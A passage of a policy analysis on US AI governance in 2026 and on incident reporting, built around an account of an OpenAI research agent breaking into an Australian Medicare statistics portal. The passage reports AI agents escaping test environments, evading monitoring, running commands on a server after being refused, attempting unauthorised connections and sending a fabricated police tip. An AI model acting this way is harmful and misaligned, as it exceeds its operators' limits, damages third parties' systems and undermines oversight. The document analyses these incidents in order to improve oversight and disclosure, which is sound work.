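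Contract terms are quick to write and change. GSA took just over seven months to go from its first draft to a clause in force, and it rewrote the text twice in that time. The clause may also become widely used, because the administration has told agencies to buy more of their common goods and services through GSA.

But a contract binds only companies that choose to sell to the government, and only while they do. GSA's clause gives agencies no power over a developer whose model an employee uses privately, or over a contractor that uses AI only for its own back-office work. It also doesn't cover every federal purchase. The Pentagon's agreements with the four AI companies were of a kind that generally falls outside federal purchasing rules, so it could negotiate its own terms with Anthropic and the others. OMB told agencies to bring existing contracts into line with M-26-04 only "to the extent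 practicable".

Very cheap deals reduce the government's leverage further. An agency that pays 42 cents for Grok cannot put pressure on xAI by withholding payment. The cap on shutdown costs for an order of that size would be about ten cents, even if the agency spent $40,000 moving its staff to another product. A suspension would still put the vendor's future sales at risk, since it offers low prices to win customers who will later pay more. That threat works only if agencies can leave, so the requirement in GSA's March draft that vendors let agencies export their data and chat histories in open formats matters for security as well as cost. The threat should also work better as GSA replaces nominal prices with payment by usage, as it has done for OpenAI.

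Small cities have the least leverage. A town that buys 30 chatbot licences at $25 a month each spends $9,000 a year, and no large vendor will rewrite its terms for that, so the town accepts the standard agreement, which the vendor may be able to change. The town could instead share a contract with other governments, as members of the GovAI Coalition do, or buy through GSA, whose schedule lets state and local governments buy information technology. GSA's March draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA, so such a town would have had the same right as a federal department to run automated tests, though it would still have needed test questions and someone to read the answers.

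## The June 2026 executive order and the White House accord

GSA's clause binds a vendor only after it has signed a government contract. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine some models before their release, if the developers volunteer. The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, traces the order partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security holes. The order also includes measures to protect computer systems from attackers who use AI.

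### Help for federal, state and local defenders

Trump gave agencies 30 days, until 2 July, for most of the defensive measures. He told the Defense Department and the committee on national security systems to put cyber defence first. CISA had to issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must follow, to speed up the defence of their systems. It also had to expand programmes that supply defensive AI tools, and make security tools easier to obtain for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

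The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. The clearinghouse is to coordinate searches for software flaws, check that the flaws are real and decide which patches should come first. Small governments most need help with setting priorities. If a model found 300 flaws in the software of the Texas county with two IT staff, and each patch took 90 minutes to test and install, the job would take 450 hours, an eighth of their working year. A list of the 20 most dangerous flaws would cut the urgent work to 30 hours.

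Trump asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) whether existing federal grants could go to applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection", a phrase that fits companies and laboratories better than counties. He did not promise counties money for patching.

The tools that CISA helps local bodies obtain may include, "where appropriate", the models the government considers most capable of hacking. A water utility could use one to find vulnerabilities in its own network before a criminal does. But a powerful AI agent inside a utility's network also needs testing, and apart from "where appropriate", Trump set no conditions on how a utility should configure or supervise it.

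### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. They had to consult the White House and the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, CISA's director and defence officials.

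A benchmark of this kind might give a model 100 copies of real networks and count how many it can break into without help. If the threshold were 60, a model that broke into 70 would be covered. The actual tasks and threshold are secret.

| Step | Who acts | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| A developer asks whether a model under development is covered | The developer, if it wishes | Nothing, unless the developer announces it |
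| Officials measure the model's hacking ability | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark | Neither the tasks nor the scores |
| The government decides whether the model is covered | The NSA's director | Not the threshold, which is classified |
| The government examines the model for up to 30 days | The developer gives access under confidentiality terms | No duty to publish findings |
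| The two sides choose "trusted partners" for early access | The developer and the government | No published list or criteria |
| The partners, and later the public, get the model | The developer | The release itself |

The government cannot approve or reject a release at any step. Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. A developer could learn that its model is covered, refuse access and release it the next day without breaking any rule in the order.

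The 30-day period is a compromise. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Participants in Gray Swan's three-week contest broke every model they tested, so a month is long enough to find serious faults, though perhaps not to fix them. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, so the developer has more time for repairs if it gives them some weeks with the model before the public release.

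### A framework that only participants can read

The White House had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August. Trump had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and policymakers expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official who replied that the government does not "broadcast" every unclassified document. The next day, White House staff briefed invited companies on the framework. Companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

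Critics with opposite views of regulation objected. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, feared that the closed process would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

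It makes sense to keep the test tasks secret, as with GSA's attack prompts, but not the framework's procedures. A small developer needs to know how long a review takes and who can become a trusted partner, and publishing that information would not help a hacker.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has also announced an AI security policy framework. It is unclear whether his office has completed it or whether the voluntary framework took its place.

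*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), released by Senator Warner's office on 4 August, announced a letter from five Democratic senators about the standards for judging a model's risk to national security. The questions in *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, include which officials decide on a model's release or continued use, and what part the NSA, CISA and CAISI play. The order answers some of these questions for covered models before release, but not for models already on sale.

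The senators had in mind a case from summer 2026, when the government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it had to switch off two models for everyone. It then reached an agreement with the administration after 18 days of negotiation. Lawmakers quoted by CyberScoop accepted that the government may have had real security concerns, but complained that officials gave no public reason at first and later described the problem as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to bypass the model's safeguards.

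The episode shows that the arrangement is less voluntary than the word suggests. Trump's June order gives the administration no power to stop a release, but the administration evidently believed it had that power from another source, and the August letter asks whether that source is export control law. A state office that had built an application on either model would have lost it without warning. An agency therefore needs a fallback, such as a second model it has already tested or staff who can do the work by hand.

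### The testing centre's agreements with developers

CAISI, now CAISSI, has its own agreements with developers that predate the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Under the May agreements, the centre will "conduct pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research", according to the announcement quoted in *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* (Burg, 2026).

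Trump gave the decisive role under the June order to the NSA rather than the centre. The Commerce Department, which oversees the centre, only has to be consulted, and the May draft did not include the commerce secretary in that consultation, according to BGR. The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging models' hacking ability, since it employs hackers and its staff have security clearances. But it works in secret by habit and by law, so its results are less likely to reach the state and local officials who buy the models.

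The centre could have filled that gap if the administration had not halted its publications in June. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to lift the halt in a letter of 26 June, arguing that published research helps American developers compete (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The centre kept testing, and in July it examined Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, with the British AI Security Institute. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, as Representative Ro Khanna noted in *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026), where he also complained that the centre no longer published such work.

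Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader. The White House had removed its director in April, and the successor had resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two anonymous former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

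Some critics fear that this will allow political appointees to soften findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre money and influence. If the centre publishes its full evaluations, outsiders can more easily check whether findings have been softened, and an official who wants to alter one has to do it in public. GSA relies on the centre's help to evaluate models for USAi, so it also has an interest in the centre's independence.

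### The accord of 29 September

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently hacked into other organisations' systems, and some AI executives had called for slower development.

The companies promised four layers of control, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including the risk that a model enters computer systems it should not. An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator are each to check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and oversee the process.

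The accord fills one page and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or test method. One company's auditor might spend a month attacking its controls, while another's spends a week reading policy documents. Both could report that the controls work, and a government buyer could not tell from the reports which audit was more rigorous.

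The companies also choose and pay their own auditors. In September Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress about its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR took part at OpenAI's invitation and that non-disclosure agreements limited what its researchers could discuss. METR did publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so an invited evaluator can still be critical, but the company decides whom to invite next time.

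Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, and neither did the heads of AMD and Palantir. Microsoft's missing signature matters more to government than the other two, because agencies use AI through its products and cloud, as New York City did for its business chatbot. However, Microsoft does have a testing agreement with the federal centre.

When AP reported on the centre in November, the Trump administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. On 3 December, members of the White House AI task force met representatives of the signatories to set dates, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. Minimum standards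 for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

The dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can ask in January whether a company has named an auditor, though they cannot learn from the appointment what the auditor is allowed to see. The White House has announced no penalty for missing a date, and a company that promised only to "aim" for a board meeting can miss it without breaking that promise.

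### Clayton's task force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October, with Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology, as vice chair. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, as a joint head. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

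The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science and technology advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the council will assess risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The task force met again on 12 November to discuss how developers and infrastructure operators should report incidents, and some of its members met the accord's signatories in December.

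It has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period is counted from the announcement. Gold counts from the charter, which would make it 12 February.

*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported the day after the announcement that CISA was not on the task force, although Trump wanted the group to coordinate dealings with critical infrastructure. CISA already works with the utilities, hospitals and local governments that need help, and in June Trump had made it responsible for getting them security tools. The intelligence and defence officials leading the task force have less experience with towns that have only two IT staff. They can consult CISA without making it a member, but then no member is responsible for asking whether a small utility could follow a recommendation.

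CISA also lacks staff. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, asked in November whether it had enough people and money to protect local governments, and Senate appropriators proposed extra funding and protection for its workforce, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Without enough staff to carry out the work, CISA would gain little from a seat on the task force.

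The choice of leaders may also narrow the subject. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge frames model safety as a national security matter and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The FTC chairman's role partly offsets this, but none of the three areas in the commissioned report clearly covers a government chatbot that gives a tenant the wrong advice.

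The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November to act as its contact with Clayton's group. The task force will organise prosecutions for the misuse of AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also takes over the work of the litigation group that the department created in January 2026, after Trump's order to challenge state AI laws. States that want federal help with AI security may therefore also face lawsuits from the same administration over their AI laws.

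### The senators' letters and the case against heavier rules

On 13 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Clayton and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. They cited tens of thousands of possible incidents in which models escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or bypassed safeguards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* sets out their requests.

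They wanted NIST and its testing centre to write standards faster, with enough money and expert staff to keep up with new models. They said the centre, the Energy Department and its national laboratories should be able to test models independently, and that qualified outside testers should add to that capacity. They also wanted the standards to cover the environments in which companies train and test models, so that agents cannot escape or exceed their permissions. Their third request was for more use of AI in defence.

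CyberScoop summarised the letter as a call to "mandate" standards and tests, but the senators' own account stresses federal capacity more than compulsion. Cantwell's separate plan of 7 October is clearer about compulsion. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, it would require audits before covered models are released, and developers would have to give testers access and disclose serious risks. Rounds signed the joint letter, but that does not commit him to Cantwell's plan.

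The two senators wrote to Clayton again on 18 November, after a week of technology failures that included a nationwide halt to flights. Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026) reported that they asked for strong security standards for AI agents and faster deployment of defensive tools. The failures supported their case less than the timing suggested. The homeland security secretary had suggested on television that AI might be to blame, but the transport secretary attributed the grounded flights to a router upgrade, and Microsoft blamed its own outage on a network change.

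The administration has two main arguments against heavier rules. The first is that they could slow American developers. In the June order, Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to his refusal to burden developers with regulation. A mandatory review could delay an American model by weeks while a Chinese competitor released its own. The second is that heavier rules could make companies less open with the government. Clayton said on 17 October that the government needs "candid and comprehensive" talks with companies to stay informed without holding them back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Developers know more about their unreleased models than any official does, and a company that expects a penalty may answer only the questions it has to.

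The information argument is the stronger of the two, but recent events weaken it. OpenAI and others disclosed several agent breakouts weeks or months late under an already voluntary regime. Clayton himself said that developers are responsible if their products hack a website, and he was considering mandatory incident reports. The argument about speed depends on the length of the delay. A thirty-day delay before a release to partners may do a developer little harm if its engineers are still testing the model, but it could do a great deal of harm if a competitor is about to launch.

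Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would make the NSA review compulsory. Developers would have to provide the model, with details of its training and safety tests, before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days for the review, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. That answers much of the objection about speed, but it would also make it easy for an understaffed NSA to let a difficult model through by missing the deadline.

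The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Cantwell is therefore in line to chair the Commerce Committee again. But most Senate bills need 60 votes, and neither majority could override a veto alone. A binding rule would need votes from Republicans such as Rounds and Lawler, or Trump's consent.

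### What the process does not ask of agencies

Suppose a developer submits a model in January, and the NSA finds that the model can break into 70 of 100 test networks. Trusted partners use it to patch their systems, and the developer adds a filter against hacking requests and releases the model to the public in March. In April, a state unemployment office connects the model to its claims system as an agent that can change payment details.

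The NSA's finding would be useful to that office, because an agent with such skills should have as few passwords as possible. The office will probably never see it, because Trump allowed officials to share the assessments with "AI developers and researchers" but did not mention the agencies that use the models. The finding also would not show how often the office's agent obeys instructions hidden in an uploaded letter, or whether it misreads the state's rules on part-time work.

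A cheaper model that broke into only 20 networks would not be covered, although it might be easier to hijack. A hacking benchmark identifies models that would be dangerous attackers, but an agency also needs to know how easily a model can be hijacked. Gray Swan's contest showed that general ability is a poor guide to that.

The accord has the same limit. An external auditor may find that a company's controls on its own models work well, but nobody audits the documents, permissions and instructions that the unemployment office added.

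A process for unreleased models can reasonably leave out deployment, since nobody yet knows who will use them or for what. OMB's memoranda and GSA's clause partly cover deployment at federal agencies. Four days after the order, Trump also signed a national security memorandum that promotes the use of advanced AI in the national security establishment and includes guardrails on it, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But neither the June order nor the accord requires states or counties to test the AI they use or gives them the results of federal tests. The government could at least send agencies an unclassified notice for each covered model, with advice on which permissions to withhold.

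Some proposals in Congress come closer to regulating how AI is deployed. Cantwell's plan includes human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and a way to challenge decisions. Gottheimer's second bill, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would ban Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill would control which models agencies use, but not how they use them. The senators' November letter mentions a test in which a Chinese Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation. Cohere, the Canadian company running the test, said the attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. An agency could apply the same restriction to an American model.

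## An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal, and the reporting of such incidents

A government can control the AI it uses, but agents run by other organisations can also reach its websites. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia had not bought the agent and did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI told the agency about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

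### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked an internal model to research medical spending as part of an evaluation. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics body. At about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it moved on to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures.

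The portal refused some of the agent's requests. OpenAI later wrote to the agency that the agent had then found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way to regain access.

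Australian officials rated the impact as low, which fairly describes the damage. But the flaw was serious, because someone who can run instructions on a server and write files to it can often do much worse than read statistics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later called the breach "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that a criminal could have found the same flaw.

Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, although Services Australia's penetration testers confirmed the flaw and its staff checked the logs. Accounts of the agents' contact with other websites conflict. When the government announced the breach in late September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described their contact with three other sites, including the Institute's, as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The emails released in November show that the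 agent tried to get non-public data from the Institute. By October the count had risen to at least five federal and state sites, and some of the data was not public.

### The 84 days

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
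| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

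Nobody noticed the break-in for up to 55 days, and OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to report it. The portal stayed online throughout, with a flaw that OpenAI knew about before the portal's owner did. The government was also slow to pass on the news, which took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

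Evidence could also have been lost because of the delay. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. On 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the flaw, an organisation that did so would have lost its record of that night. It would then have had to rely solely on OpenAI's account of what the agent did.

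Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and had learned to inform people "even with partial information". He agreed that the breach might not have become known if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on its review, which goes back to November 2025.

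OpenAI also said that it now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had let it alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases. The government is considering a duty to report AI incidents, which OpenAI supports, and plans AI safety legislation in 2027.

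### The American government websites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways. The agents are confirmed to have accessed public information on two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, and Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information and no changes to the SEC's systems, according to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

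Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office and failed. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reported that the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases, and that OpenAI was still reviewing the claim. Transluce also described misuse of other federal sites and of state sites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

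### Why tests of an agency's own AI would miss this

Services Australia could have tested every chatbot and agent it owned without finding this flaw, which was in an old statistics portal. GSA's tests of models, OMB's rules for high-impact AI and the question set that might have saved New York's chatbot all apply to systems the government has chosen to use. The Australian case calls for ordinary security work on every public-facing system, including old ones that nobody thinks of as AI projects. A penetration test would probably have found the flaw, since the agency's testers confirmed it within days of knowing where to look. The minister for government services has since asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform.

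Persistent agents make neglected websites riskier. A person who wants a medical spending figure and gets an error page usually gives up or sends an email. An agent can try hundreds of other requests in minutes, even without any malicious intent. The Texas county with two IT staff might have an inspection database that a contractor built in 2011 and nobody has updated since. If the county has no address for reporting security problems, even a developer that wants to report a break-in may not know whom to tell.

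### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the means of human oversight or the operator's limits on its task, including implicit limits. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The Medicare break-in fits the definition of a control incident, and the agent's failed attempt to access the Institute's data was probably at least a near-miss.

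An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection. The county agent that follows hidden text in a pay slip is acting on an attacker's instructions, while the one that searches the tax database with a password it found has departed from its task by itself. After an injection, the operator looks for the attacker and closes the channel, but after a control incident it has to find out why the model overstepped and why nothing stopped it.

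The Mitiga co-founder calls the exclusion a blind spot, since hijacking is a danger for every organisation that deploys agents. The exclusion does less harm than this suggests, because a hijacking can still count as a cybersecurity incident under older rules. However, victims often cannot tell whether an agent was hijacked. Services Australia could see requests arriving at its server, but only OpenAI had the agent's instructions and reasoning. A developer should therefore notify the victim before it classifies the incident.

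The agencies' examples of control incidents include some that need not involve hacking, such as unauthorised payments, unauthorised use of physical equipment and unauthorised messages to outsiders. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not discover it for 72 days, according to TechRadar.

The practices fall into five phases:

| Phase | Practices | Example |
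|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare staff | Give the agent only the access its task needs, through a monitored gateway |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; protect the monitors | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundaries |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; shut down the activity | Keep logs, including rejected actions, and pause similar agents |
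| Recover | Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public | Send timelines and transcripts to the victim's security staff |

The agencies advise developers to limit agents to a strict list of approved network addresses where possible. That alone might not have protected the Medicare portal, because a list drawn up for research on medical spending could well have included the portal. OpenAI would also have needed a gateway that detected when the agent stopped requesting statistics and started sending commands.

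National Law Review explains that the advice on notifying government is for developers to first meet their legal duties, including any to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement. They should then voluntarily give the NSA and the federal testing centre CAISSI details of control incidents and near-misses, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. These reports help the government learn about models but are less useful to a county, because neither body normally deals with local governments. The practice of notifying affected parties covers the county, but only if the developer can find someone there to tell.

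National Law Review expects the practices, though voluntary, to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. It also advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations, where appropriate, so that the findings stay confidential in court. Companies that follow this advice closely may withhold some facts that the agencies want them to share with victims.

### The gaps in NIST's workshop report

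On 2 November NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a workshop it had held in May with more than 400 participants. Its subjects for future work include monitoring, evidence, information sharing and the division of responsibilities. The list reflects participants' views from before the summer's break-ins and does not measure how often each problem occurs, but the Medicare case illustrates several of these problems.

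Ordinary security tools watch networks, devices and user accounts, and may miss an agent that has accepted an injected instruction or changed its behaviour. Disconnecting one machine may not contain an agent that holds credentials for several services. Investigators also struggle to reproduce an incident because a model can respond differently to the same input, so they need the original logs, which often belong to the model's developer, a cloud company or a reseller. Participants asked for contract terms on incident notification, evidence and audit rights, and for clear lines of communication between these companies, according to ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site.

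Such terms would help an agency whose own agent misbehaves. GSA's clause already covers part of this for language models that handle government data. But Services Australia was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agent entered its portal. A large buyer could also require a vendor to report any unauthorised access by its agents to the buyer's systems, whether or not the buyer had paid for the agent. The federal government could demand this for all its agencies, but a county that buys nothing from the developer would need a law to give it the right to hear about a break-in.

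Besides revising its incident-response guidance, NIST plans to examine its advice on keeping logs and to set up a group in which organisations can compare their experience. Keeping logs longer would be a cheap improvement, given how close 84 days is to 90.

### When the reporting clock starts

| Scheme | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| October practices | No fixed moment | "As early as feasible" for telling the public, where appropriate |
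| OpenAI's disclosure terms of September 2026 | Apparently when OpenAI has judged how much investigation an incident needs | 6 or 12 business days to tell the public |
| OpenAI's stated practice since the Medicare case | When it learns of a possible breach, even if it lacks the full facts | Immediate notice to the affected party |
| GSA's contract clause | When the contractor discovers an incident that may affect government data | 72 hours |

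The wording for the practices comes from The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The article also mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how many hours it allows. Under a 72-hour rule that ran from discovery, Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 58 days after the break-in. A rule that ran from the end of the investigation might have changed nothing, because OpenAI spent those weeks trying to establish the facts, and it would reward a company for investigating slowly. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help until the developer discovers the incident, so a reporting duty also needs a duty to monitor agents.

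Counting the reporting deadline from the first suspicion takes up staff time. OpenAI stresses that a notification does not mean a security incident took place, and some of its notices concern only a weak design that the owner may want to fix. If a county received 20 such notices a year and each took six hours to check, its two IT staff would lose 120 hours, two-thirds of the time they could spare for testing AI. A short first notice giving the site's address, the time and the suspected flaw would let them identify the urgent cases. A fuller report could follow within two weeks.

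### Legal protection and penalties for silence

Slides from the May workshop, included in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting, which policymakers often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments so that all of them learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. Legal protection suits information sharing, because companies lose little by staying out of a voluntary exchange and may fear lawsuits if they join. Because victims can't act on a notice they never receive, penalties are better suited to incident reporting.

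According to CNA, officials at the White House task force's November meeting discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. A hospital or water utility that reports an attack is usually its victim. If it expects a fine or a lawsuit for admitting a break-in, it has a reason to keep quiet, and other hospitals can then fall to the same attack. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields defensive monitoring that might otherwise break surveillance law, already offered some protection, but it was due to expire in December 2026.

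The case for shielding a developer is weaker when its own agent broke in. Full immunity would leave the victim to pay for repairs and give the developer less reason to contain its next agent. A narrower protection could stop regulators from using the report as evidence of a violation, while still letting the victim sue over the break-in. Developers would then lose nothing by reporting candidly, which partly addresses Clayton's worry that rules will make companies less open.

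Penalties for failing to report a breach work only if someone might discover the failure. Suppose that disclosing a breach costs a company $3 million in legal fees, repairs and lost business, and that outsiders have a one in twenty chance of discovering a breach it conceals. If they discover it, the company pays the same $3 million plus a $10 million fine. The expected cost of concealment is then $650,000, so a company that cared only about money would not report the breach. For disclosure to be the less expensive choice, the fine would have to exceed $57 million, or the chance of discovery would have to rise to about one in four.

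Kwon's admission that the Medicare breach might never have come to light suggests that the chance of discovering such incidents can be low. Independent researchers make discovery more likely, and CNA notes that AI companies disclosed some of the summer's breakouts only after such researchers had found them. Auditors with access to a developer's logs could raise the chance further. In September, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks but have no regulatory powers. The board could publish what went wrong, but it would still need to learn that an incident had happened.

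## Binding law: the EU AI Act and the Illinois audit law

The board that Senator Markey proposed could explain AI incidents but not order anyone to prevent them. The European Union (EU) gave regulators that kind of power in its 2024 AI Act, which sets duties for public authorities as well as companies. In July 2026 Illinois passed a narrower law that requires the largest AI developers to hire outside auditors. The most relevant duties start in December 2027 and January 2028, so there is little enforcement to judge them by.

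### Government uses that count as high-risk

The Act regulates AI mainly by its use. It bans a few practices, leaves most software alone and attaches most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. *Annex III*, the legal list as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists eight high-risk areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including public benefits and emergency calls), policing, migration, and courts and elections. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift, can also be high-risk.

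The EU's list overlaps heavily with OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but it still includes software that watches students for cheating, which OMB dropped in 2025. Like OMB, the EU leaves out national security.

A listed use escapes the category under almost the same four exemptions as in Texas, such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, provided that the system does not profile people. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, shows where the EU's executive draws the line for benefits:

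| Tool | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags applications for a fraud check by a person | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports that the case handler must also review | Exempt |
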